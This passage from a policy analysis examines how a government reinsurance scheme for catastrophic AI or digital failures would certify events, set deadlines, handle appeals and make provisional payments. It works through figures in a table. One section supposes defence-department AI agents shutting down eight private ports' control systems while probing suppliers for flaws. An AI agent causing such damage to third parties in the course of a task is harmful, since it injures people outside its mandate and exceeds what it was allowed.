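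Relying on specialists works only if they know what the minister expects of them. GAO found in 2020 that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security understood Homeland Security's role in certifying terrorism differently. The Treasury had no written agreement with Homeland Security or the Department of Justice. It completed agreements with both in December 2021, 19 years after TRIA became law. With AI, officials would also have to decide in advance who could demand a developer's records and who could interpret them.

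A technical agency would understand those records better. But it might be slow, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was after Three Mile Island, and it would probably have no experience estimating insured losses. It could also be judging its own work. If the agency had tested a model and found it safe three months before a disaster, certifying the event could embarrass the officials who approved the model.

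A panel could combine a computer scientist, an insurance specialist and a lawyer. The best candidates will often have worked for an AI company or an insurer and may have conflicts of interest, so the law would need several alternates for each place. The government should appoint the panel before any disaster, because choosing members afterwards would delay the decision and let each side lobby for sympathetic members.

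A private body like the Cyber Monitoring Centre would be freer of political pressure. But it might lack the power to demand records from a developer, and legislators could be reluctant to let a body they do not control commit billions of dollars of public money. It seems better suited to estimating the size of a loss than to deciding whether the event qualifies.

A private body could estimate the loss, a technical agency could collect the records, and a standing panel could decide whether the event met the definition. The finance ministry would then make the payments. The official who has to find the money would therefore not make the decision, though four organisations might take longer than one. A single deadline for the whole process would limit the delay.

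### When the government uses the same AI

The government itself could have caused the disaster. Suppose a defence department runs AI agents that search its suppliers' networks for security flaws, and the agents shut down the control systems of eight private ports. The insured loss is $4 billion, and most of the evidence is secret.

A finance minister would have three reasons not to certify. The government would owe money under the reinsurance scheme, certification might help the ports to sue it, and a public inquiry could reveal how the agents worked. A military technical agency would have similar reasons. An independent panel would be better placed to decide, but only if it could see the records. If the government refused to release them, insurers might suspect it of hiding its own mistake.

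The law could transfer the decision automatically to the panel whenever a public body had built, deployed or directed a system involved in the event. Panel members with security clearance would examine the evidence in private and publish only their conclusion and as much of their reasoning as they safely could. If the government withheld records that the panel had asked for, the panel could assume that they supported certification, so that the government would not save money by keeping evidence secret.

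The statute would also have to omit California's and New York's exclusion for lawful activity by the federal government. Otherwise the panel might have to refuse the ports' claim, however clear the evidence was.

### How long should the certifier have?

The right deadline depends on what the certifier must establish. After the faulty update that stopped work at 20,000 companies, records of the outage could show within days that a digital system had failed. Britain's 21-day deadline might be enough under a law covering any catastrophic digital failure, provided a rough loss estimate was ready. If the law covered only AI, investigators might need several weeks to confirm that a model was at fault, and 90 days would be safer.

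Neither period would be reliable under a law that required the certifier to identify the attackers. Governments took more than seven months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. An official forced to decide sooner might refuse to certify an attack only because the evidence was not ready. The House bill's extension partly addresses this, but an insurer could still wait up to a year to learn whether it was covered.

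Insurers should be able to set a deadline running by requesting a decision, as they can in Britain. To prevent thousands of requests about minor failures, the law could require a group of insurers to show that they had received claims worth, say, a tenth of the certification floor. The certifier would then have to publish either a decision or an extension, with a new deadline and reasons. If it published neither in time, the law could treat this as a refusal, which insurers could challenge immediately.

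An AI certificate could also have more opponents than a terrorism certificate. Insurers might object to losing their exclusions, and a developer might object to a finding about its model. Letting each sue separately would recreate the delays of the World Trade Center litigation. It would be better to have one combined appeal to a tribunal, open to anyone whose insurance rights the decision changed. The tribunal could decide for itself what the statute meant, but overturn findings of fact only if the evidence could not reasonably support them. Developers could contest their liability later in court, since the certificate would not settle it.

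### Paying before the decision is final

A provisional certificate could release some money while investigators finish their work. Britain already allows provisional payments when only the amount of the loss is uncertain. If Pool Re faces large losses and expects to run short of money in the next quarter, HM Treasury can pay it based on estimates. The two sides correct the payment once actual losses are known, and Pool Re returns any excess. The event must already have a certificate or a favourable tribunal finding, so this precedent does not cover a mistaken decision about whether the event qualifies.

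Suppose a scheme for digital failures has a certification floor of $2 billion and pays 80 percent of insured losses above an industry retention of $1 billion. Three weeks after the faulty update, the certifier knows that the model failed, and the best estimate of insured losses is $4 billion. The government would owe $2.4 billion on that estimate. It issues a provisional certificate and pays half, or $1.2 billion. The table shows three ways the case could end nine months later.

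| Final insured loss | Final decision | Government's share | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Certified | $3.2 billion | Government pays another $2 billion |
| $2.2 billion | Certified | $960 million | Insurers return $240 million |
| $1.8 billion | Refused, because the loss is below the floor | $0 | Insurers owe $1.2 billion |

The first two corrections are manageable because paying only half the estimated share keeps most overpayments small. The government could reduce overpayments further by requiring insurers to show which claims they had paid.

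The third is much harder, because insurers may already have passed the money on to their customers. If cautious insurers expected to return it all at once, they would leave it in the bank, and the provisional payment would achieve little. The government could let them keep the money, but that would reward high early estimates. Treating the money as a loan would be a fairer compromise. Insurers could repay the $1.2 billion over six years, at $200 million a year, and no policyholder would have to return a payment. Some small insurers might still fail before repaying their share, and the government would have to accept that loss.

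Provisional certification therefore works best when the main uncertainty is the size of the loss. Under a scheme modelled on TRIA, the certifier would also have to establish a coercive motive, and investigators might take months to discover that the attackers only wanted money. Reversals would then be more common, and each could apply to the whole payment. The House bill makes certification irrevocable, so Congress would have to create the provisional certificate as a separate legal step.

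Policies that exclude AI losses need a separate rule for provisional certificates. Suppose a retailer with such a policy loses $2 million, and the law cancels the exclusion once an event is certified, even provisionally. The insurer must then pay the retailer. If the certifier later refuses final certification, the insurer has paid $2 million that it never owed. The government should reimburse the full amount. A loan would be unfair, because the insurer would have to repay it even though only the government's mistake had required the insurer to pay the claim.
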